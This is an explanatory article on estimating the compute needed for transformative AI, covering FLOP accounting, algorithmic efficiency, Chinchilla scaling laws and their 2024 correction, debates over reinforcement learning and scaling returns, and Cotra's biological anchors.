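# How much computing power AI would need to transform the economy

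## The question and its units

Building and running an artificial intelligence system both take a great deal of arithmetic, called *compute*, which computer chips carry out and engineers can roughly count. Forecasters have tried to estimate how much compute AI would need to change the world economy on a large scale, and to compare that amount with the compute companies will be able to buy and power in a given year. The forecast date is the first year in which companies could buy and power the required amount.

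The available compute is easier to estimate than the required compute, because analysts can count chips and follow the construction of data centers. Nobody can observe the required compute, so forecasters infer it from the human brain, from the way AI models have improved as they grew, or from economic models in which machines gradually take over tasks. Their estimates differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

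All of this assumes that compute is the main limit on AI progress. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, the data scientist Hannah Ritchie (2026) names two drivers of progress, the compute used in training and the know-how that gets more out of the same chips. If compute matters most, chip factories and electricity grids limit the pace, but if know-how matters most, progress could be much faster and a forecast that counted only chips would predict too late a date. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, published in 2023 by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, argues that compute matters most. It notes that most of the impressive systems of the preceding decade would have been prohibitively expensive to train in 1980. It adds that better algorithms may themselves come from having more compute to experiment with, though it calls this speculative and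 adopts it only tentatively.

### Counting operations

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. The totals are so large that researchers write them in scientific notation, where 1e24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. They measure training runs in total FLOP and chip speeds in FLOP per second. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the H100, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick, has a rated speed of 1,979 teraFLOP per second, or about 2e15 FLOP per second. At that speed, a single H100 would complete the training of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, in about two and a half hours.

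The rated speed holds for numbers stored in 8 bits. The H100 is about half as fast with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, so two training runs with the same FLOP total can take different amounts of hardware. FLOP per second is also an imperfect guide to how well a chip runs a finished model, which depends on memory too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that gains in running models can be much larger than gains in raw speed.

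*Training compute* is the total computation used to produce a model. A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the computer repeatedly predicts the next token (a short piece of text) and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Training compute grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and a common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11, or about 3e23 FLOP.

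*Inference compute* is the computation used to run a trained model. As a rule of thumb, inference takes two FLOP per parameter for each token, so GPT-3 needed about 3.5e11 FLOP per token, or 3.5e14 for a thousand-token answer. The compute used to train GPT-3 could therefore have produced about 900 million such answers. A developer pays for training once, but inference costs grow with the number of users.

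Two conventions make compute figures hard to compare. Epoch AI uses "training compute" to mean only the final training run, excluding the experiments before it. By that definition, GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 overall, since the company's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The final run also has two stages, and some published figures cover only the first. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) distinguishes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, from reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

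### The scale of past training runs

The figures below are physical FLOP, with no allowance for better algorithms.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 4e21 | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3e23 | 75 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2e25 | 5,000 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5e26 | 125,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 1e27 | nearly 250,000 |

The figure for Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, comes from Epoch AI. Epoch lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known and estimates that frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian translation of a New York Times article by Aatish Bhatia (2026). Bhatia's figure for GPT-2 is 5e21, slightly above the one in the table.

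OpenAI's progress was less steady than the table suggests. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT model was roughly 100 times as large as the last until GPT-5 reversed the trend in 2025. If GPT-5 had followed the trend, its pretraining would have taken 1e27 FLOP, about what Bhatia estimates for GPT-6 Astra a year later.

Even the first digits of the recent figures may be wrong, because AI companies rarely publish their training compute. According to Ritchie, outside estimates can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30, and researchers have no estimate for half of the models, mostly those at the frontier. A factor of 30 is larger than the difference in training compute between GPT-4 and Grok 4. GPT-6 Astra appears to have used twice as much compute as Grok 4, but it may not have used more.

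Anthropic disclosed some information in December 2026, when its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate the computing power used to train its Claude models. Most of those released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 1e26 FLOP each, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because the claim covers only "most" models.

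Some frontier models in 2026 used a fifth or less of the estimated compute of Grok 4, a 2025 model, so physical FLOP alone is not enough to rank models by ability.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

The missing quantity is *algorithmic efficiency*, which is how much capability a method yields per FLOP, relative to a reference year. Suppose a method from 2023 needs 1e22 FLOP to reach a test score that took 1e23 FLOP with 2020 methods. Its algorithmic efficiency is 10, relative to 2020. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A run of 1e25 physical FLOP with the 2023 method is 1e26 effective FLOP in 2020 terms, because a developer in 2020 would have needed 1e26 FLOP to get the same result.

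Erdil and Besiroglu found in 2022 that the training compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs for image recognition, had halved roughly every nine months, a gain of about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI cites this result with a warning about its wide uncertainty. For language models, published estimates range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. An essay on software progress in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10 times a year for all training combined, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, though its author admits that the guess might change from day to day.

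The same essay gives a reason to doubt that a single multiplier is enough. Researchers compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16 FLOP, and a naive extrapolation to 1e23 FLOP gives more than 20,000 times. Because the advantage grew with the size of the run, the transformer's efficiency relative to the LSTM can only be stated for a given scale. The largest figure is uncertain, since the experiments stopped at 1e18 FLOP and the extrapolation covers five further orders of magnitude.

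Algorithmic efficiency, as people usually measure it, also includes gains from better training data, and the essay attributes most of the progress to data. The name is therefore somewhat misleading, but the definition still works because it covers any reduction in the compute needed for a given result, whatever the cause.

### Converting from one year to another

Suppose some level of AI would need 1e30 FLOP of training with 2020 algorithms. If the compute required halves every nine months, it halves four times in three years, so the same AI would need one-sixteenth as much with 2023 algorithms, or about 6e28 FLOP. The two figures are the same estimate in different units, just as one price can be given in the dollars of two different years.

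The assumed rate matters a great deal. At 2 times a year, the low end of the essay's interval, three years give a factor of 8 and a requirement of 1.3e29. At 10 times a year they give a factor of 1,000 and a requirement of 1e27, about the size of the largest run of 2026. One rate leaves the goal more than a hundred times out of reach and the other puts it within reach already. (The 10 is a guess about recent progress, reinforcement learning included, and may well be too high for 2020 to 2023.)

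Leaving the year off a figure causes even larger errors. With the same nine-month halving, the invented requirement falls by a factor of 256 over the six years from 2020 to 2026, from 1e30 FLOP to 3.9e27. A run of 1e27 physical FLOP in 2026 therefore falls short by a factor of about four. The shortfall is the same in 2020 terms, where the run comes to about 2.6e29 effective FLOP against a requirement of 1e30. Comparing the physical 1e27 with the 2020 requirement of 1e30 gives a shortfall of a factor of a thousand, while crediting the better algorithms to both sides, by comparing 2.6e29 with 3.9e27, makes the run appear to exceed the requirement by a factor of about 65.

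### What determines the effective compute of a run

Four factors multiply together:

effective training compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × share of compute given to the run × algorithmic efficiency

The second factor, FLOP per dollar, can be estimated from Grok 4's training run. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Dividing the 5e26 FLOP it actually performed by that cost gives about 1e18 FLOP per dollar. At their rated 8-bit speed, the chips would have performed nearly 1.8e27 FLOP in the same time, more than three times as much. Chips in a real run fall short of that because they sit idle part of the time until data arrives and may work in 16 bits. A forecaster who takes the price per FLOP from a chip's specification sheet will therefore underestimate the cost of training severalfold.

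Suppose a company spends $5 billion on compute in a year at this price, which buys 5e27 FLOP. If it uses a tenth of that for one training run and the rest for experiments and customers, the run receives 5e26 FLOP. If its algorithms are 16 times as efficient as those of 2020, the run has 8e27 effective FLOP in 2020 terms. Doubling any one factor doubles the result, so a company can reach the same effective compute with more money, cheaper chips, a larger share for the training run or more efficient algorithms.

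People forget the share more often than any other factor. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research, training and inference together used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers combined probably used less than half. One run gets only part of one developer's portion. The size of a data center can also mislead, because its owner need not devote all of it to a single model. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data center in December 2025 could carry out more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size each month at 16-bit precision, or over 4e26 FLOP a month. Figures for future supply usually leave out the fourth factor as well. For example, Epoch AI's estimate that data center campuses planned for 2030 could support runs of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP is in physical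 FLOP.

### Required for what?

Estimates of the requirement aim at different outcomes, and headlines tend to run them together.

*Transformative AI* is AI of any kind that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI prefers definitions based on effects to the term "artificial general intelligence", which usually means software that can do everything a human can. Its reasons are that the term doesn't specify which human to compare with and that a collection of narrow programs might transform the economy first. Epoch AI's framework gave a 47 percent probability that transformative AI would arrive before 2043.

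*Automation of all cognitive tasks* means that AI can do any work that consists of handling information. Nearly 40 percent of jobs in the United States can be done entirely remotely, and they account for a disproportionate share of output. *Automation of all work* adds everything else, such as nursing, plumbing and harvesting fruit. This work requires robots, and skills that a robot learns in simulation may transfer poorly to reality. More training compute might not close that gap if the problem is a lack of data. An estimate of the training compute needed to automate cognitive work is therefore at best a lower bound for automating all work.

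*Explosive growth* is growth of world output above 30 percent a year. Whether it happens depends on what people do once they have the AI. In a simple model from the same Epoch AI article, the human brain performs 1e15 FLOP per second, software does as much useful work per FLOP as the brain, and a dollar buys 4e17 FLOP. Growth then passes 30 percent a year if society reinvests perhaps 45 percent of its output in new computing hardware. With the same AI, growth would be slower if society reinvested a smaller share.

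The model also shows why the compute needed to train AI can't be used as an estimate of the compute needed for economic growth. Training requires a one-time total of FLOP, while running AI workers requires a certain number of FLOP per second for as long as they work. If each worker needs 1e15 FLOP per second, a million of them would occupy about half a million H100s running at their full rated speed, whether training them took 1e26 FLOP or 1e30.

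## What scaling laws say more compute buys

To estimate how much training compute some level of AI requires, a forecaster needs a rule that relates compute to performance. The best-tested rules are scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data or compute. The loss measures the model's error in predicting the next token, and is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

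### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the loss of transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute, as long as the other two were plentiful. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by the same factor. The law for compute was

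L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

where C is the training compute and C₀ a fitted constant. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89.

This formula can't hold forever, because it lets the loss fall toward zero and human text is partly unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their laws for data and compute would contradict each other at about 9e23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, so the laws would have to fail by that point. In 2020 they thought it was many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-4 used more than 20 times that much compute in 2023.

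The 2020 laws also implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The largest models of the next two years followed this pattern. They grew to hundreds of billions of parameters, while developers trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind showed that the advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared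 with 60.0 percent for Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the older result partly on its training schedule, which was the same for every model and made short runs perform worse than they could have. Later researchers found other causes, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025). One was that the 2020 team had not counted the parameters that encode the vocabulary, which matter more in small models. The same study varied the assumptions behind the Chinchilla analysis and found that its advice still held.

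### The best split between parameters and data

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their training runs in one formula:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and L the loss at the end of training. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to its limited training. The constants A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. Together the two terms make up the *reducible loss*, the part that more compute can remove. Compute enters through the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token:

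C = 6ND

With C fixed, a larger model must train on fewer tokens, since D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula gives the reducible loss as a function of N alone:

A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

The first term falls as N grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Solving this together with C = 6ND gives the best split:

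N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so a hundred times the compute should go into ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. Putting the best N and D back into the formula shows that the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this split is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company with many users may prefer a smaller model trained on more tokens, because it costs less to run.

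### The compute needed to halve the reducible loss

The 2022 paper gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla has N = 7e10 and D = 1.4e12, so its training took 6ND, or about 5.9e23 FLOP. The size term is 406.4/(7e10)^0.34 = 0.0835 and the data term is 410.7/(1.4e12)^0.28 = 0.1632. The reducible loss is their sum, 0.247.

With these exponents, reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.1535. Halving it takes 2^(1/0.1535), or about 91, times as much compute if the developer always uses the best split between model size and training data. Starting from Chinchilla, it would take about 76 times as much, because by these constants Chinchilla was too large for its data and the larger run could use the best split. Both multiples are in physical FLOP and assume no algorithmic improvement since 2022.

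The constants in the 2022 paper's formula were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a chart in that paper by reading the position and color of each dot, then fitted the formula again. They suspected an error because the published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20, and because its confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that they had rounded the exponents too coarsely and that their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values.

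| | Constants of 2022 | Corrected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 |
| Chinchilla's size term | 0.0835 | 0.0815 |
| Chinchilla's data term | 0.1632 | 0.0752 |
| Chinchilla's reducible loss | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| Chinchilla's total loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Compute to halve the reducible loss, at the best split | 91 times | 49 times |

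The two fits nearly agree on Chinchilla's total loss but not on how much of it compute can remove. Under the corrected constants, Chinchilla's split between parameters and tokens was already close to the best one, so halving its reducible loss would take about 49 times its training compute. That is about 2.9e25 FLOP, somewhat more than the estimate for GPT-4, and the best split would be about 540 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens. Even the corrected figures are rough, because the standard error of E, the irreducible loss, is 0.03, about a fifth of Chinchilla's reducible loss.

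By the same formula, Gopher's reducible loss is 0.182, and a model with the optimal split between model size and training data from the Chinchilla result would have reached that loss with about half of Gopher's compute. The better split therefore doubled algorithmic efficiency relative to Gopher, with no new hardware or model design.

### From loss to ability and revenue

Halving the reducible loss in this example lowers the total loss only from 1.97 to 1.90. The geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from 13.9 to 15.0 percent. The formula doesn't show whether the improved model could do an accountant's job, so forecasts that start from loss need further assumptions to predict transformative AI.

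A fall in loss is hard to interpret, partly because loss is an average over all kinds of text. A small decline could reflect slightly better guesses everywhere, or a large gain on the few tokens that decide whether a calculation comes out right. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step. It also says that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

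Revenue is even less directly tied to scaling laws, since it also depends on what a model costs to run and what competitors offer. Bengio and colleagues cite GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though its technical gains were in line with scaling laws. GPT-5 then beat it on a range of tests despite a smaller training run. They conclude that additional scaling may not always bring a proportionate economic return. This is a single case, and it counts against larger training runs as a product strategy more than against the scaling laws, which correctly predicted the technical gains.

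### Seventy times the compute for each step

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay on the website of the research institute Forethought, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used the same laws to question how well scaling works. GPT-3 was visibly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 than GPT-3, but each step took about 70 times as much training compute. Ord argues that in almost any other field, people would see such an increase as proof that a method was scaling badly. By the 2020 law, halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. In Ord's view, better algorithms do not change the pattern, because they reduce the compute needed for every level of performance by the same factor, so the ratio between one level and the next stays the same.

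Ord's figure of a million is much larger than the 49 in the table because it refers to the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. By the corrected formula, 70 times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 53 percent. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that the reducible loss might be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it could bring a significant gain in ability. Each step in the GPT series thus took much more compute but removed roughly half of the remaining reducible loss, if developers split the compute well.

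People also use "diminishing returns" in different senses. In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern reserves the phrase for results worse than the known power laws predict. By that standard, a 70-fold step doesn't count as diminishing returns, because the laws always implied steep costs. Ord agrees that the laws have been impressively smooth but objects to the price, since a developer could run out of money even if its models improved exactly as the laws predict.

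Whether the price is too high depends on how AI's value grows with its ability. Ord allows that economic benefits might grow much faster than the technical measures, since AI that replaced a large share of human labor would justify enormous costs. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a forum post, adds that a thousandfold increase in compute might be a bargain if a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not.

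OpenAI has published graphs in which its compute and its revenue both roughly triple each year. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online discussion of Ord's essays, Ben West cited these graphs to object that the exponential cost may not matter if revenue grows as fast as compute. Ord replied that growing revenue was probably paying for more compute rather than resulting from it, and doubted that ten times the compute in one year would have brought ten times the revenue. A few annual totals can't settle this, because compute and revenue would rise together under either explanation.

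Better algorithms can substitute for the extra compute in some of the steps. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the same rate held for much larger models, which is uncertain, better algorithms alone would cut the compute needed by a factor of 70 in four to five years.

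### Reinforcement learning

The laws above describe pretraining. Since late 2024, developers have also put much more compute into reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, describes this as a response to stalled growth in pretraining. Total training compute has risen since then, but we can't tell from the total how much went to pretraining.

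Reinforcement learning initially used very little compute compared with pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 3.75 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining on its model R1-Zero. OpenAI then used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for its reasoning model o3 as for the earlier o1. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4's reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as its pretraining.

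Khatri and colleagues looked for a counterpart to the pretraining laws, in experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They measured the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solved and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, R_max is the ceiling that the method approaches, C_mid is the compute needed to achieve half of the gain, and b is the steepness of the curve. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run correctly predicted the next 50,000. The ceiling depended on the method, so a developer who compared methods only on short runs could choose one that stops improving early. For example, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

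These tests cover a narrow range. The run went to twice the compute used to fit the curve, whereas Bengio and colleagues report that pretraining laws have held across six orders of magnitude in model size. Grok 4's whole training run took an estimated 246 million chip-hours. Work from October 2026 has not extended the range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the S-curve and a simpler logarithmic formula both fitted the data well and reliably predicted results in mathematics up to twice the compute. Predictions for coding and planning were less steady.

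Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, extrapolated further in two video games, predicting performance at up to 100 times the compute. They had to replace the game score, which did not extrapolate well, with a rating based on how often one trained program outscored another. Their largest run used 1e19 FLOP, tens of millions of times less than Grok 4. They also found that the best model size did not grow steadily in one of the games, and they argue against expecting scaling laws for arbitrary tasks.

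The main public evidence on how frontier models improve with more reinforcement learning and inference compute is a pair of charts that OpenAI released with o1. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares their slopes. On AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high school students, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that slope, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's later curve for o3 roughly agrees, rising from 26 to 88 percent with a 10,000-fold increase.

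Ord expects the compute needed to scale up reinforcement learning to grow quickly. When reinforcement learning used 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold added only 9 percent to total training compute. Once the two are equal, as they apparently were for Grok 4, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord guesses that a gain as large as one GPT generation would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. He starts from earlier estimates that 1,000 times as much inference compute can substitute for 100 times as much training compute, then doubles the three orders of magnitude to six.

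Ord attributes the poor returns to how little information the model receives. In pretraining, the model is corrected on every token, whereas a long task that ends only in success or failure provides at most one bit, perhaps after a million generated tokens. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that such tasks yield about a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. This ratio does not measure how useful the information is, and a bit about whether a difficult plan worked may be more useful than a bit about the next word.

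Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the factor of 10,000 rests on a few points read from charts without absolute numbers. More importantly, it argues that the slope can change. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method improved more than twice as fast with each tenfold increase in compute as a common older one, although at much smaller scale. If OpenAI's methods improved that much after o3, the factor of 10,000 would shrink to 100, the same as for inference. Ord's figure is therefore best read as an estimate for OpenAI's methods in 2024 and early 2025.

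### Thinking time

A trained model can also give better answers if it uses more inference compute on each question. Reasoning models do this by generating intermediate steps before they answer, often thousands of tokens. Ord found that on tests that require reasoning, scores commonly rose from 20 to 80 percent with 100 times the compute, though some models leveled off earlier. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of percentage points until the score approaches its limit.

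Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from longer answers. Ord compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from before and after the company added reasoning training. The training helped somewhat at equal answer length, but most of the gain came from answers about 30 times as long, which require extra compute for every question.

However, the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent of them, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token from the newer model cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of only about three in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given level of performance generally falls by a factor of five to ten each year, but warns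 that tests may overstate the abilities of the small models that make answers cheap.

Users still pay full price for the newest abilities at first. In the February 2026 discussion, Ord predicted that compute scaling would contribute perhaps half as much to AI progress as it had since 2020, with appreciable slowing from 2027 onward. He added that reinforcement learning mainly improves skills whose results a program can check, so test scores in mathematics and coding may overstate progress elsewhere.

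### What developers have not published

Outsiders can't check most of these estimates, because developers keep the necessary figures secret. OpenAI's charts for o1 show relative compute but no FLOP totals, and Ord notes that companies often treat the training curves of frontier models as confidential. Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could feasibly share, including how fast their internal algorithmic efficiency grows and how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and inference.

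The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a predicted loss for a planned pretraining run of 1e28 FLOP, but the prediction assumes 2022 methods and enough training data. No comparable public formula covers reinforcement learning at the frontier.

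## Estimates based on the human brain and evolution

Scaling laws don't show how low a model's loss must be for it to transform the economy, so some forecasters start from the human brain, which can already do the work, and estimate how much computation went into producing it. The most influential estimate of this kind comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report on transformative AI (TAI) for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy.

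Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a single model that would be transformative when run in many copies. Her figures are the total FLOP needed to train it with 2020 algorithms. She estimated separately how quickly better algorithms would reduce that requirement.

### The brain's computing speed

The starting figure comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts about how many FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain at any task, given the right software.

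The method Carlsmith trusts most counts signals between neurons. The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on 0.1 to 2 signals per second, for a total of roughly 1e13 to 1e15 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second, a range he finds plausible.

He gives less weight to a second method, which takes the computing power machines need to do the work of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third method sets an upper limit by combining the brain's energy use with the minimum energy physics requires for computation. He thinks 1e15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 1e21 at under 10 percent.

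A single H100 chip is rated at about twice the 1e15 FLOP/s figure, but to match a brain it would also need enough memory, fast enough connections and the right software. Training that software takes far more compute than running it.

### From the brain to a training run

Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much computation as the brain, or 1e16 FLOP per second, because the designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than nature's. In a brief comparison she cites, human technologies typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts.

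She measures the model's speed in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. A model that reads a thousand times as fast as a person can therefore perform 1e19 FLOP in an ordinary second and still count as a model that performs 1e16 FLOP per subjective second.

She next estimated the number of parameters. Typical neural networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input, and she guessed that a model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. A model running at 1e16 FLOP per second would then have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. She settled on about 3e14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3 had.

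The training compute follows from

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples, with K about 1,700 and α about 0.8, a relationship that she drew from machine learning theory and from existing models. H is the *effective horizon length*, the number of subjective seconds that each example lasts. It is roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. When a model predicts the next word, that takes about a second, but when it runs a business, it might take years.

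Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. The case for a long horizon is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution improved that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training might have to compare models over similar periods.

The case for a short horizon is that human feedback can reward good intermediate steps, and that long chains of reasoning consist of short steps that a model can learn separately. Skills learned on short problems may also carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 played at a high level with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts around 20 minutes.

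She therefore used three ranges, with medians of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and about one year. The calculation for the middle one runs as follows:

1. One example lasts 8.8 hours, or 3.2e4 seconds. At 1e16 FLOP per second, processing it once takes 3.2e20 FLOP.
2. The model has 3e14 parameters, so it needs 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8, or about 6.5e14, examples.
3. Multiplying the two gives about 2e35 FLOP.

The examples would add up to about 650 billion years of subjective experience. The report's median is lower, at 3e34 FLOP. Cotra multiplied probability distributions instead of single values, and the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians.

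The rule for the number of training examples is now out of date. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter would give this model 6e15 examples, about nine times as many as the old rule, and would require about nine times as much computing power. The choice of horizon matters much more, because moving from the short range to the long one multiplies the computing power required by about ten million.

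Cotra also applied the formula to a smaller goal, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. With 3e9 parameters, 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one hour, the formula gives 2e25 FLOP, or about $200 million at 2020 prices. She concluded that it was unsurprising nobody had built one. OpenAI used about that much compute to train GPT-4, released in 2023, but did not train it to learn video games.

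### The six anchors

The three horizons are three of the report's six *anchors*, each a different way of deriving the requirement from biology.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like model, examples of seconds to minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, one parameter per byte of the genome | 3e33 | 10% |
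| Medium horizon | Brain-like model, examples of minutes to days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like model, examples of weeks to years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that the requirement is larger than any anchor predicts. Later summaries give somewhat different figures. Epoch AI's summary gives 15 percent to the short horizon and 20 percent to the long one, and blogger Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) puts the evolution anchor at 1e45 FLOP.

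The lifetime anchor starts with a brain running at 1e15 FLOP per second for 32 years (about 1e9 seconds), which gives 1e24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI models need far more data than people do. GPT-3 had already trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading. She doubted this anchor because companies could already afford such runs and would have had a strong reason to try them.

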